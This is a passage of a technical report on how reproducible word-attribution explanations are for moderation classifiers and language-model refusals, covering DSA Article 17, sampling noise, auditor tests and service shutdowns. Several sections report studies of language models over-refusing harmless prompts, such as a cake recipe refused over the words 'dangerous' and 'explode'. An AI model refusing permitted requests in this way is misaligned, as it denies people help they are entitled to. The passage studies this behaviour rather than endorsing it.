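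Averaging also preserves any bias in the perturbation scheme. For example, if the audit's mask placeholder itself raises or lowers a service's score, it affects every post in a similar way. Another team using the same placeholder would reproduce the resulting averages, but a team that deleted the words instead might not.

The average is of limited use to someone whose post was removed. It may show that a classifier tends to react to the word "gay", but not whether that word changed the decision on their post, where an insult alone might have been enough for removal.

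### What Article 17 requires

In the European Union, Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires hosting services to give affected users a "clear and specific statement of reasons" for moderation decisions. It does not require a list of attributions. According to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the duty covers removing, disabling or demoting content because it is illegal or breaks the service's terms, as well as suspensions and similar restrictions.

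The statement must describe the restriction to the user and give the facts and circumstances on which the decision was based. It must also identify the law or contractual term concerned, explain why the content falls under it, and describe how to contest the decision. Where applicable, it must disclose whether the service used automated means to find the content or make the decision.

Article 17 does not mention feature attributions, classifier scores or thresholds. For the toy comment, a platform could state that automated software detected two personal insults, that a named rule forbids them, and that the user can appeal. It would not need to run LIME. The duty to be specific arguably requires a platform to identify the offending passage in a long post, which it could do by quoting the passage, without assigning numbers to its words.

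An attribution list cannot replace a statement of the rule that the post broke. A high attribution for "idiot" shows that the word raised the classifier's score, but not why the platform's terms forbid it in this context. If a human reviewer removed the post for a threat that the classifier had missed, the list would give the user the wrong reason.

According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights* (2026), platforms received 165 million internal appeals against moderation decisions in two years and reversed 30% of those decisions. These figures suggest that a misleading explanation could affect many people, though they don't show whether attributions would have helped anyone appeal.

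Suppose a platform with a threshold of 0.5 included the top LIME word in its statement about the toy comment. Because the two insults are tied, the seed would determine which one was named, and deleting only that word would not restore the comment. The platform could instead report the results of deleting each insult separately and then both together. This takes three queries and no random draws, and the user can see that both words must be removed.

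## Explanations of refusals by language models

An analyst can fit a surrogate directly to the number a moderation classifier returns, but a language model refuses a request in text, which the analyst must convert to a score before computing an attribution. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, note that model-agnostic attribution methods typically target models with well-defined outputs. They call the problem fundamentally ill-posed for models that generate text, and add that the volume of output hinders explanation. The text also varies, since most models choose their words partly at random and may answer a request they previously refused.

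### Choosing a score

| Score | What the analyst needs | What the attributions describe |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the answer opens with a set phrase | Token probabilities | What makes that phrase likely |
| Share of sampled answers that a judge labels as refusals | Answers only | What makes a refusal likely, as this judge defines it |
| A separate safety filter's probability of "unsafe" | The filter's output | The filter, whatever the language model would have done |
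| Similarity to the answer first received | Answers and a similarity measure | What keeps the answer like the first one |

The opening-phrase score doesn't depend on randomly sampled answers, because the model computes the probabilities before it picks a word. But the score can change when only the wording of a refusal changes. Suppose a model refuses a request 90% of the time with or without a certain word. With the word, every refusal opens with "I'm sorry", and without it, half of them open with "I can't" instead. Removing the word lowers a score based on "I'm sorry" from 0.9 to 0.45, so the word appears to cause half of the refusals even though it causes none.

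*EVOREFUSE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two refusal rates, one from matching typical opening phrases in the answers and one from a GPT model acting as judge. On 582 harmless prompts written to provoke refusals, Llama-3.1-8B had nearly the same rate by both measures, 65% and 66%. After safety training, the same model's rates on another set of harmless prompts were 47% by opening phrase and 55% by judge. After training meant to reduce needless refusals, the opening-phrase rate on the 582 prompts was the higher of the two, at 32% compared with 25% by judge. An analyst who validates a refusal score on one model therefore can't assume that it still works after the model is updated.

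Judges also differ. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, had two language models label the same 35,005 answers to harmful prompts as refusals, partial answers or full answers. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 87% of them refusals and Claude 3.5 Haiku 80%. The treatment of partial answers can matter even more. One request for copyrighted content got 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full answers in 20 runs, so its refusal rate is 10% or 65% depending on whether partial answers count as refusals. These differences don't shrink with more queries. The choice of judge and labels is part of the scheme, like the choice of what replaces a deleted word, and two analysts who choose differently will converge to different explanations.

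Scoring outputs by their similarity to the first response can reverse an explanation. If a model refuses a prompt 90% of the time, one analyst in ten will receive an answer first and use it as the reference. That analyst's attributions describe what keeps the model answering, so a word that raises the refusal rate gets a negative score.

### The model or a filter

Refusals are easier to explain when a separate filter makes the decision. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) applies SHAP to a classifier's probability that a prompt is unsafe, adds up the attributions of each word's fragments, and highlights every word whose total is above a threshold. The method needs no sampled answers, and its masks follow a structured pattern instead of a random one. Everything in the earlier sections about classifiers applies to such a filter.

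An outsider often can't tell whether a refusal came from a filter or from the language model. The service may check the prompt before the model receives it, check the answer afterwards, or rely on the model's training. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) tested only models with public parameters and warns that closed systems may refuse by substantially different mechanisms.

A surrogate fitted to the combined behaviour may describe neither part. Imagine that a filter blocks every request containing "idiot", while the model behind it ignores that word and declines half of the requests containing "stupid". With all masks weighted equally, the attributions are:

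| What the analyst explains | "idiot" | "stupid" |
|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 1 | 0 |
| Model alone | 0 | 0.5 |
| Service as a whole | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The last row correctly describes the service, which may be all a user cares about, but it would mislead someone who wants to know which part to fix.

Repeating the prompt gives a weak hint about whether a filter produced the refusal. A filter usually returns the same fixed message every time, but a model can also repeat itself without one. With no filter and the temperature (the setting for how randomly the model picks words) at zero, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical answers to 73% of Larsen's prompts, while Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 18%.

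### The noise in a yes-or-no answer

The toy scores can be read as refusal probabilities. A model refuses a request with both insults 90% of the time, a request with one insult 70% of the time and a request with neither 10% of the time. An analyst who can't see these probabilities deletes words at random, sends each perturbed request to the model once and records 1 for a refusal or 0 for an answer.

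The limit explanation stays at 0.4, 0.4 and 0, because the average of the ones and zeros for each mask is its refusal probability. But each record now misses the surrogate's value for two reasons. The surrogate misses the true probability by 0.1, as before, which contributes 0.01 to the residual variance. The record also differs from the true probability $p$, with variance $p(1-p)$. This is 0.09 when $p$ is 0.9 or 0.1, and 0.21 when it is 0.7. A quarter of the masks keep both insults, half keep one and a quarter keep neither, so the total is

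$$0.01+\tfrac14(0.09)+\tfrac12(0.21)+\tfrac14(0.09)=0.16 .$$

Using sampled answers instead of scores raises the root-mean-square residual from 0.1 to 0.4, and the standard error of an attribution from $0.2/\sqrt n$ to $0.8/\sqrt n$. The analyst needs sixteen times as many queries for the same precision. For example, a standard error of 0.02 requires 1,600 answers instead of 100 scores, and someone has to judge each generated answer. Pairing each subset with its complement removed all of KernelSHAP's sampling error in the toy comment, but it doesn't cancel this noise because the model draws the two answers separately.

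The variance of a yes-or-no record can't exceed 0.25, so under this scheme the standard error is never much above $1/\sqrt n$ in a large sample, whatever the model does. For LIME's default of 5,000 perturbations, that limit is about 0.014, which is still too large to rank 30 words reliably if they share a refusal probability of 0.9.

Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the randomness but also changes the quantity being explained. If the model then refused whenever refusal was the more likely outcome, the attributions would match those of the removal decision at a threshold of 0.5, and each insult would receive 0.5 instead of 0.4. These attributions would not describe the behavior users see if the service runs at a higher temperature.

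#### New perturbations or repeated answers

It is tempting to ask for several answers to each perturbation and average them. If an analyst has $B$ queries and spends $m$ on each perturbation, the number of perturbations falls to $B/m$ and the standard error becomes

$$2\sqrt{\frac{0.15+0.01\,m}{B}} .$$

Repeating masks doesn't change the contribution of the random answers, but it increases the contribution of the misfit because the analyst sees fewer different masks. The table shows four ways to divide 1,000 queries.

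| Perturbations | Answers to each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.025 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.028 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.032 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.051 |

With a fixed budget, it is therefore better to draw new perturbations than to repeat old ones, unless the request is so short that the analyst can try every mask. Sending each of the eight masks in the toy example 125 times gives a standard error of 0.024, slightly lower than with 1,000 random draws, because the balanced design removes the misfit's contribution to the error. A 20-word request has far too many masks for this.

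Repeating a few queries is still useful. Collecting two answers per perturbation raises the standard error by only 3%, and half of the average squared difference between the two answers estimates how much of the noise comes from the model's randomness. Repeating the unaltered request is more important because it measures the refusal rate that the explanation is supposed to account for. If the model refuses a request one time in five, a list of trigger words would be misleading without that rate.

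### How often the decision itself changes

Larsen measured this for four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each received 876 harmful prompts from two standard test sets, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. The table gives the percentage of prompts whose label (refusal, partial answer or full answer) changed at least once.

| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
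| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 27.7 |

These percentages depend on the number of runs. A prompt with a 90% chance of refusal and a 10% chance of a full answer shows both outcomes in 41% of sets of five runs and 88% of sets of twenty. The last column is higher partly because it covers more runs. Flip rates from studies with different numbers of runs aren't comparable for the same reason.

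The explanations also depend on the labels. On average across the four models, 24.9% of prompts changed label at least once in 20 runs. The figure falls to 17.8% if partial answers count as full answers, and to 11.4% if they count as refusals. More than half of the prompts that changed label therefore moved only between refusals and partial answers.

The changes at temperature zero look odd, since the model should always pick its most probable word. Larsen suspects rounding differences in the graphics processors, which handle many requests together. Some of the changes came from the judge. For 154 prompts, Qwen 2.5 gave five answers that matched exactly, yet the Claude judge gave mixed labels to nine of these sets. The same check on Llama found one mixed set in 643. The judge ran at a temperature of 1.0, which probably contributed, and using such a judge to explain refusals adds its noise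 to the model's.

For most prompts, a single answer is a fair guide. With Llama, one answer matched the majority label of five in 98.7% of cases at temperature zero and in 90.3% at 1.0. Both figures are slightly inflated because the single answer was one of the five. The instability is concentrated in certain subjects. Among 112 prompts that Larsen sorted by keyword as copyright requests, the most common label accounted for only 57% of the runs on average, against 99% for 15 prompts about self-harm. An explanation of a copyright refusal therefore concerns an outcome that is much less stable across runs. Even when a model consistently refuses a prompt, the explanation can be noisy, because deleting words can produce borderline versions of the prompt. In the toy request, the masks with one insult contribute most of the noise.

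Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, drew 100 answers per prompt and found failure rates of about 5.5% at temperature zero, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. Any answer that wasn't safe and coherent, including gibberish, counted as a failure. These averages can't show how often a decision flips, because a rate of 5.5% could mean that every prompt fails occasionally or that a few prompts fail every time.

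A companion paper, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026), treats each answer as an independent yes-or-no trial, as the calculation above does, but cautions that answers from a live service may be correlated, for example through temporary server conditions. With a correlation of only 0.05 between every two answers, a batch of 100 would estimate the refusal rate no more precisely than 17 independent answers. An analyst who sends all queries in one afternoon may therefore get a standard error that is too small and a result that doesn't recur the next week.

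### Attribution methods for random outputs

Shapley values assume that each subset of features has one value. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines what happens when that value comes from a newly generated answer. In the usual calculation, most subsets appear several times, and their positive and negative terms cancel in the total. If the program queries the model again each time, the answers differ, so the terms no longer cancel and the attributions need not sum to the full prompt's score minus the baseline.

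Their remedy is to store the first answer to each subset and reuse it. This restores the sum property and saves queries, but they acknowledge that it can make the model look less random than it is. In the toy request, with one stored yes-or-no answer for each of the eight subsets, the attribution of each insult has a standard deviation of 0.29 around its expected value of 0.4. The attribution of "plan", which has no effect on refusals, has a standard deviation of 0.25. The attributions still add up exactly every time, so the sum property does not show that they are precise.

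Sampling several answers for each subset and averaging them brings the attributions closer to their expected values. Naudot and colleagues note that the attributions still don't add up to the required total if the program draws new answers each time it uses a subset. Storing each subset's average and reusing it would solve both problems. In the toy case, reducing the standard deviation of an insult's attribution to 0.02 would take about 210 answers per subset, or nearly 1,700 queries in total.

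*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) presents a method that compares each word's effect with random variation. The method replaces a word with others of similar meaning and samples several answers to the original and altered prompts. It then compares the similarity between the two groups of answers with the similarity within the original group, which shows how much answers vary with the random seed alone. Each word gets an effect size and a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the word had no effect. In the paper's clinical example, none of the five top-ranked words had a significant effect. Rauba and colleagues take this as confirmation that the model is stable, but it also means that the ranking could be due to chance.

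They also found that rankings of words by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a correlation of 0.14, and that such correlations fluctuated with few samples and stabilized with more. Without the correlation between two runs on the same model for comparison, we can't tell from the 0.14 how much the models differ. The method would also need a different score to explain refusals, because the current one registers any change in meaning, including a change from one kind of refusal to another.

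Another way to avoid the noise is to keep the answer fixed instead of drawing new ones. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) computes the probability the model assigns to the exact words of one response. In tests with random sampling, this was the most frequent of 500 responses, so a second analyst has a good chance of selecting the same one. The method requires token probabilities, which many commercial services withhold, and it would explain only one particular wording of a refusal.

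*Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) shows in an appendix that the variance of a subset's score is the sum of a part from the generated text and a part from the judge, provided the judge's errors are independent and average zero. That assumption suits a numerical grade better than a yes-or-no label. If a judge mislabels 5% of refusals and 5% of answers, a refusal probability of $p$ is measured as $0.05+0.9p$, and every attribution shrinks by a tenth. More queries would reduce the variance of the attributions but would not correct this shrinkage.

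Rezaee and colleagues' method needs only the text of prompts and responses. They train one network on many of these pairs to score how well the sentences of a prompt fit those of a response, then train a second network to pick the prompt sentences that best account for a chosen output sentence. The trained networks don't query the language model, so variation in its answers adds no noise to the explanations. However, someone else who trains a separate pair of networks may get different explanations, and Rezaee and colleagues describe the result as observational, not causal. Refusals seem hard for this method to explain because their wording is so uniform that the same sentence fits thousands of prompts, and a one-sentence request gives the second network only one sentence to pick.

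### When deletion changes the request

Deleting words from a request can turn it into a different request, which the model may be right to treat differently. For example, one of the harmless prompts in Yuan and colleagues' collection asks for a Spanish translation of the sentence "How to make a bomb". Deleting the words about translation leaves only the dangerous question.

Suppose a model refuses a request to translate a question 30% of the time, always refuses the question on its own, and never refuses the translation instruction alone or an empty prompt. With the instruction and the question as two features and all four masks weighted equally, the question's attribution is 0.65 and the instruction's is −0.35. The 0.65 is the average of the question's effect with the instruction present (0.3) and with it absent (1), so most of it comes from a request the user never made. Within the actual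 request, the question's effect is 0.3, which is the entire refusal rate to be explained.

Other deletions leave only a fragment of a sentence, and the model may ask what the user means. The analyst then has to record this reply as a refusal, an answer or neither. If it counts as an answer, any word that the sentence needs to make sense will seem to cause refusals. Yuan and colleagues had a similar problem with whole prompts. Their mixed category of partial refusals includes irrelevant replies and statements that the model doesn't know a fictional character's passport number.

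Replacing words with fluent alternatives avoids the sentence fragments that deleting them can leave. *LIME-LLM* (2026) has a language model write one natural sentence for each mask, though a model asked to rewrite an alarming request may soften it or refuse. Wu and colleagues replaced words by hand. Llama-3.1-8B refused to give a recipe for "a dangerous cake that could explode with flavor" but complied when "dangerous" became "bold" and "explode" became "burst". The request is the same in substance, so the comparison isolates the effect of the wording, but it can't show how much each word contributed because both changed together.

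### Agreement with annotated trigger words

Yuan and colleagues' October 2025 study is the most direct test of attributions for refusals. Their dataset has 340 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as "How do I destroy my inbox before Monday morning?", and 240 unsafe ones for comparison. Annotations mark the words that might cause a refusal. The researchers used three methods to explain refusals by Llama-3.1-8B and compared the highlighted tokens with the marked words.

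| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.76 |
| Feature ablation (masking one token at a time) | 0.71 |

This measures plausibility, meaning whether an explanation names the words a person would expect. A program that looked up alarming words in a dictionary could score well without querying the model. The marked words are also the same for every model, although the models behave differently. DeepSeek-R1 fully or partly refused 4% of the harmless prompts, and Qwen2-VL 27%. The presence of a marked word can't be the whole reason Qwen2-VL refused the additional prompts, since DeepSeek-R1 received the same words and answered.

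The ranking of the methods is also uncertain. The paper doesn't report how many prompts the accuracy is based on. Llama-3.1-8B answered 91.6% of the harmless prompts, so if the test used only its mistaken refusals, there were about 29. With one verdict per prompt, each accuracy would then have a standard error of about 0.07, which is larger than SHAP's lead over Integrated Gradients. It is also unclear what counts as a match. If every token is scored, highlighting nothing in the inbox question would score 0.89, provided "destroy" is the only one of its nine words that is marked.

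Yuan and colleagues do not report seeds, the number of perturbations or any repeat runs for the attributions. Integrated Gradients and feature ablation have no sampling seed, so repeat runs should give nearly the same attributions if the score is a probability from a fixed model. Whether SHAP's attributions are as stable depends on the algorithm and the score. Two SHAP runs that each picked one word per prompt could both match the annotation with an accuracy of 0.82 and still name different words on as many as 36% of all prompts.

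## How an auditor with query access can repeat an explanation

An auditor who can query the classifier behind a decision can compute an explanation independently and compare it with the provider's. How closely the two should match depends on what the auditor is trying to reproduce. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) adopts a distinction between the values an experiment produces, its findings and the conclusions people draw from it. Much the same distinction applies to explanations.

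### Three levels of success

The strictest standard requires the auditor to repeat the provider's computation, including the random draws, and get the same attributions to the last reported digit. A match confirms that the program the provider describes produces the published attributions. It does not show that they are accurate, because a fixed seed also reproduces the sampling error.

Agreement within sampling error is a less demanding test. The auditor keeps the provider's scheme, draws new perturbations, and checks whether the resulting attributions differ from the published ones by no more than the random draws would explain. If so, the published numbers are typical of the scheme, not the product of one unusual seed.

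By the loosest standard, an explanation is reproducible if the conclusion people draw from it still holds under a different reasonable perturbation scheme, even if the numbers differ.

An explanation can meet both of the stricter standards and still fail the loosest. In the toy comment, LIME's default scheme for text gives "plan" a limit attribution of 0.07, and large runs with different seeds all give values close to that. The other three schemes compared earlier give the word zero. The conclusion that "plan" helped to get the comment removed therefore depends on LIME's weights, whereas the two insults count equally under all four schemes.

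### What the provider has to disclose

| Item | For identical numbers | For agreement within sampling error | For the same conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact version | Exact version | Exact version |
| Score explained | Category and any conversion to a label | Same | Same |
| Input processing | Every step, including length limits | Same | Same |
| Perturbation scheme | Recipe and code | Recipe | Enough detail to choose a real alternative |
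| Sample size | Exact number | Exact number, or standard errors | Not needed |
| Kernel width, penalty and feature selection | Exact settings | Exact settings | Not needed |
| Background data | The same rows | The same rows, or the rule for drawing them | The population they represent |
| Seed | Seed and order of draws, or the perturbations themselves | Not needed | Not needed |
| Software version | Exact versions | Any defaults that affect the scheme | Not needed |

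Providers can easily overlook input processing when they document a service. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text and that its documentation did not mention this limit. In a longer comment, deleting a harmless word near the start moves later text into the scored part. If that text contains an insult, the score rises and the harmless word gets a negative attribution. An auditor who instead replaced words with placeholders of the same length would not see this effect, and could not explain why the two methods gave different results without knowing about the limit.

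Unreported software defaults cause similar problems. An auditor who reads "LIME with 5,000 perturbations" still does not know whether the program sorted numerical columns into bins. When Patel turned LIME's default binning back on, the surrogate's median $R^2$ on the same census data rose from 0.545 to 0.623 because the surrogate was fitting different features.

The fact sheets that Sokol and Flach propose would cover part of the list. Each sheet describes an explanation method under five headings: functional requirements, operational requirements, usability, safety and validation. Sokol and Flach also advise giving each sheet a version number. An auditor also needs the settings of the run, so a published explanation should include both the sheet's version number and a record of the run.

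The provider may not know everything on the list either. A website that rents a hosted classifier can disclose only what the vendor tells it. The 2024 audit by Hartmann and colleagues covered five moderation services, and four of the vendors disclosed no model version.

### Why a seed does not carry over between libraries

A seed is a starting value for a random generator. The same seed produces different numbers in a different generator, and may do so in a different release of the same software. NumPy, Python's main numerical library, has an older generator whose output its developers keep fixed and a newer one whose output may change between releases. The statistical language R changed its standard sampling function in version 3.6.0, so the same seed can select different items before and after that release.

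Two programs can also use the same random numbers differently. One may draw the number of words to remove and then choose which ones, while another makes a separate draw for each word. The programs may order the features differently too. If one lists the toy words in the order they appear in the comment and the other lists them alphabetically, the mask 1, 0, 0 keeps "stupid" in the first and "idiot" in the second.

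Patel derived a separate seed for each combination of person and repeat, so the explanations did not depend on how the program divided the work among processors.

A provider can avoid all these problems by publishing the perturbations with the classifier's scores. For a comment of 30 distinct words, 5,000 masks take up less than 19 kilobytes. The auditor can then redo the regression with any library, and resend some of the perturbations to check whether the classifier still returns the same scores. If a language model filled in the masked words, the provider has to publish the completed texts, because the masks don't record the words the model chose.

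### Comparing the provider's numbers with the auditor's

To test for agreement within sampling error, the auditor should choose the settings and the threshold before seeing any results, as Patel did by writing them into a configuration file. The auditor then runs the explanation with several seeds and uses the standard deviation of each attribution across runs as an estimate of the seed-noise floor.

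If $s_P$ is the standard error of the provider's attribution $\hat w_P$ and $s_A$ that of the auditor's attribution $\hat w_A$, the two differ significantly at the 5% level when

$$|\hat w_P-\hat w_A|>1.96\sqrt{s_P^2+s_A^2}.$$

In the toy case with equal weights, a run with 1,000 perturbations has a standard error of $0.2/\sqrt{1{,}000}$, or about 0.0063. If each party makes one such run, the threshold is $1.96\times\sqrt2\times0.0063$, or about 0.018, and two honest parties would differ by less than that on a given word in 95% of cases. If the auditor gets 0.40 for "idiot" and the provider reports 0.41, the seed could explain the difference of 0.01, but it would be unlikely to explain a difference of 0.03 if the provider reported 0.43.

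The auditor usually sees only one run from the provider and so cannot measure the provider's standard error, $s_P$, directly. If both use the same perturbation scheme, $s_P$ equals the auditor's standard error multiplied by $\sqrt{n_A/n_P}$, where $n_A$ and $n_P$ are the auditor's and provider's sample sizes. The provider therefore has to disclose $n_P$, even though the auditor draws new perturbations.

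Comparing the provider's number with the average of several runs makes the test more sensitive. With ten runs of 1,000 perturbations each, the threshold falls to about 0.015, which allows for the roughness of a floor estimated from only ten runs. Adding more runs cannot lower the threshold below about 0.012, because the provider's number still contains the error of a single run.

#### Testing many words at once

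The 5% error rate applies to each word separately, so in a 30-word comment two honest parties would have roughly a 79% chance of at least one significant difference if the errors were independent. Patel handled the same problem with Holm's procedure, which does not require independence. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit.

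For the toy comment, with one run of 1,000 perturbations from each party, the results might be:

| Word | Provider | Auditor | p-value | Holm's limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "idiot" | 0.370 | 0.400 | 0.0008 | 0.017 | Significant difference |
| "stupid" | 0.419 | 0.400 | 0.034 | 0.025 | No significant difference |
| "plan" | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.58 | 0.050 | No significant difference |

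Without the correction, the auditor would also have reported a discrepancy for "stupid".

An auditor who checks many decisions should use the number of decisions, not the number of runs, as the sample size. Five runs on each of 120 decisions give 120 independent cases, not 600, because runs on the same decision differ only in their random draws. Patel therefore reduced each person's runs to one value before testing.

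### Testing for agreement

A test may find no significant difference because it has too little data. Suppose an undisclosed setting moved the provider's limit attribution for "idiot" from 0.40 to 0.37 and left the noise unchanged. The test would miss this difference about 81% of the time with 100 perturbations each, and about 8% of the time with 1,000 each. A provider who wanted to pass could therefore benefit from a small sample.

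In an equivalence test, the auditor assumes that the two parties' attributions differ unless the data show that they agree. The auditor first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, and then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the two attributions. The parties agree within the margin only if the whole interval lies inside it. This is equivalent to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin. The next table uses a margin of 0.02 for the toy comment, with a single run from each party.

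| Perturbations per party | Smallest significant difference | Largest difference that shows agreement | Chance of showing agreement if the limits are identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.055 | None | 0% |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 45% |
| 5,000 | 0.008 | 0.013 | Over 99% |

With 1,000 perturbations, a difference of 0.01 is inconclusive because it is neither significant nor small enough to show agreement. With 5,000, it is both, so the parties' limits probably differ, but by less than the auditor decided would matter.

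The auditor has to set the equivalence margin according to how the explanation will be used. An auditor checking whether "idiot" outranks another word needs a margin well below the gap between their weights. To claim that the whole explanation agrees, the auditor has to show equivalence for every word. This requires no correction for multiple tests, because the claim fails if any word fails, but a long list of words needs a larger sample to pass.

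### Varying the scheme

Agreement within sampling error doesn't test the perturbation scheme. To test it, the auditor should write the explanation's conclusion as a sentence, choose two or three alternative schemes with a reason for each, and check whether the sentence still holds. These schemes should also be chosen in advance, because for almost any explanation, someone who keeps trying schemes will probably find one that contradicts it.

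For text, the auditor can instead delete one word at a time, which involves no random draws and takes only 31 queries for a comment of 30 distinct words. For a table, the auditor could change the background data, but a new reference group also changes the question the explanation answers, as in the earlier loan example with all applicants and refused applicants.

If the conclusion fails under an alternative perturbation scheme, the auditor has shown that it depends on the scheme, not that the provider made an error. In the toy comment, "idiot" gets a weight of zero if it is always replaced with an equally toxic insult. The provider's weight of 0.4 is still correct for deletion, but the statement "this word caused the removal" should be qualified with "compared with leaving it out".

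### Query limits, prices and missing scores

Ten runs of 5,000 perturbations take 50,000 queries. The table shows what this would involve for a comment of up to 100 characters. The limits and prices for four of the services come from Hartmann and colleagues' 2024 audit, and the costs ignore any minimum charge. For OpenAI's service, the limits are the current ones for free accounts, 250 requests a minute and 5,000 a day.

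| Service | Limit | Time for 50,000 queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 20 a second | 42 minutes | $5 |
| Azure Content Moderator, paid | 10 a second | 83 minutes | $20 |
| Google Natural Language | 10 a second | 83 minutes | $25 |
| Perspective | 1 a second | 14 hours | Free |
| OpenAI moderation, free account | 5,000 a day | 10 days | Free |

None of these obstacles is serious for a single contested decision, but they matter for audits of thousands of texts. In the 2024 audit, the SHAP analyses of Perspective and Microsoft's service took two weeks of continuous requests.

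An auditor can also save queries. A text with 12 distinct words has 4,096 masks, so an auditor with a free OpenAI account can score all of them in a day and remove seed noise from the auditor's side. For longer texts, the auditor can estimate the standard error from batches within a single run, as in Covert and Lee's stopping rule, instead of making ten full runs.

Some services return only labels. In the toy case, this makes the standard error 2.5 times as large, so the threshold for a significant difference between two runs of 1,000 perturbations rises from 0.018 to 0.044. Each party would need 6,250 perturbations to bring it back to 0.018. More queries can't remove the disagreement that arises when the provider explains scores and the auditor sees only labels. Each insult's attribution converges to 0.4 for the score and 0.5 for the label, so the two parties will differ by 0.1 in any large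 sample. If a comment scores so high that no perturbation changes its label, the auditor's attributions are all zero.

### Identical requests with different scores

A hosted model may return slightly different scores for the same text. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Servers process requests in groups, and the size of the group can affect the order of the additions.

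To measure this, an auditor can send the original text 20 times, spread over several days. In the toy case, if scores vary by about 0.001, two parties who use the same 1,000 masks will typically get attributions that differ by about 0.0001. "Identical numbers" should therefore mean identical to two or three decimal places when the model runs on someone else's servers. Variation of this size barely affects comparisons between runs with different seeds, where sampling error is far larger, but it can change a label when the score is very close to the threshold. Random refusals by language models add much more noise, which the auditor has to include in the floor.

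### Models that change between decision and audit

A person may contest a decision months after it was made, and by then the classifier may have changed. Pozzobon and colleagues measured such a change in Perspective by rescoring about 99,000 prompts that an earlier team had scored with it before September 2020. In February 2023, 11,676 of the prompts scored above the toxicity threshold of 0.5, down from 21,744. That is a fall of 46%, though the paper reports 49%.

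Scores also changed over much shorter intervals. In a benchmark about six months old, rescoring the stored outputs of 37 language models moved one model from 35th to 23rd place for toxicity. Rescoring also lowered a measure of worst-case toxicity from 33.2% to 23.6% for a toxicity-reduction method published only a few months earlier. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement from Perspective that would explain such a large change.

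Comparing attributions would reveal a discrepancy after such an update, but an auditor could not tell whether the classifier had changed or the original explanation was wrong. In the earlier example, an update moved the exact attributions from 0.4 for each insult to 0.3 and 0.5. This difference of 0.1 far exceeds the threshold of 0.018.

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmarks keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. For a contested decision, the most useful control set is the list of perturbations used to produce the explanation, with their scores from the day of the decision. If the classifier still returns those scores, any disagreement between the auditor's explanation and the original comes from the perturbation scheme or the regression. If it doesn't, the auditor can still check the regression against the stored scores, but has to trust the provider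 that those scores are genuine.

#### Fixed versions

A vendor can let auditors query an unchanged model for a while by keeping a fixed version available. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* criticises OpenAI's moderation service for offering a single name, omni-moderation-latest, behind which the model may change. But OpenAI's page for the model also lists a dated version, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, and describes such versions as a way to keep behaviour consistent. If a website uses the dated name and records it, an auditor can query the same version. The name omni-moderation-latest doesn't allow this, because OpenAI plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously and warns that rules based on its scores may need recalibration.

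In *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, Kivlichan promises that scores will be much more consistent across future moderation models. That would help websites that rely on a fixed threshold, but it would help less with explanations. Explanations depend on scores for fragments of text that few users would post, and a new model could score those fragments differently even if it scored ordinary comments the same.

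Providers also shut down fixed model versions. *Deprecation notice*, a message from OpenAI to developers, said that a group of older models would be shut down in three to six months. One was a search version of GPT-4o dated 11 March 2025, due to shut down on 23 July 2026. An outside auditor would have had about 16 months to check an explanation of that model's behaviour.

### The moderation services that researchers use

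Perspective is the most urgent case. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day, and Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it. Jigsaw stopped handling requests for access and for higher limits in February 2026. At one query a second, an existing user who started on 7 October could run about 1,500 LIME explanations of 5,000 perturbations each before the shutdown.

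| Service | Position in October 2026 | What an auditor can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Closes on 31 December 2026 | Existing users can query it until then |
| OpenAI moderation | Active and free | Query the dated version from September 2024 |
| Azure Content Moderator | Microsoft retires it on 15 March 2027 | Query it until then |
| Amazon Comprehend, toxicity detection | Active | Query it, if Amazon has not changed the model |

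Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers will still be able to look up these scores after Perspective shuts down, but they can't use them to fit new local surrogates, which need scores for altered versions of each text. An explanation can be checked after the shutdown only if someone has saved the scores of its perturbations beforehand.

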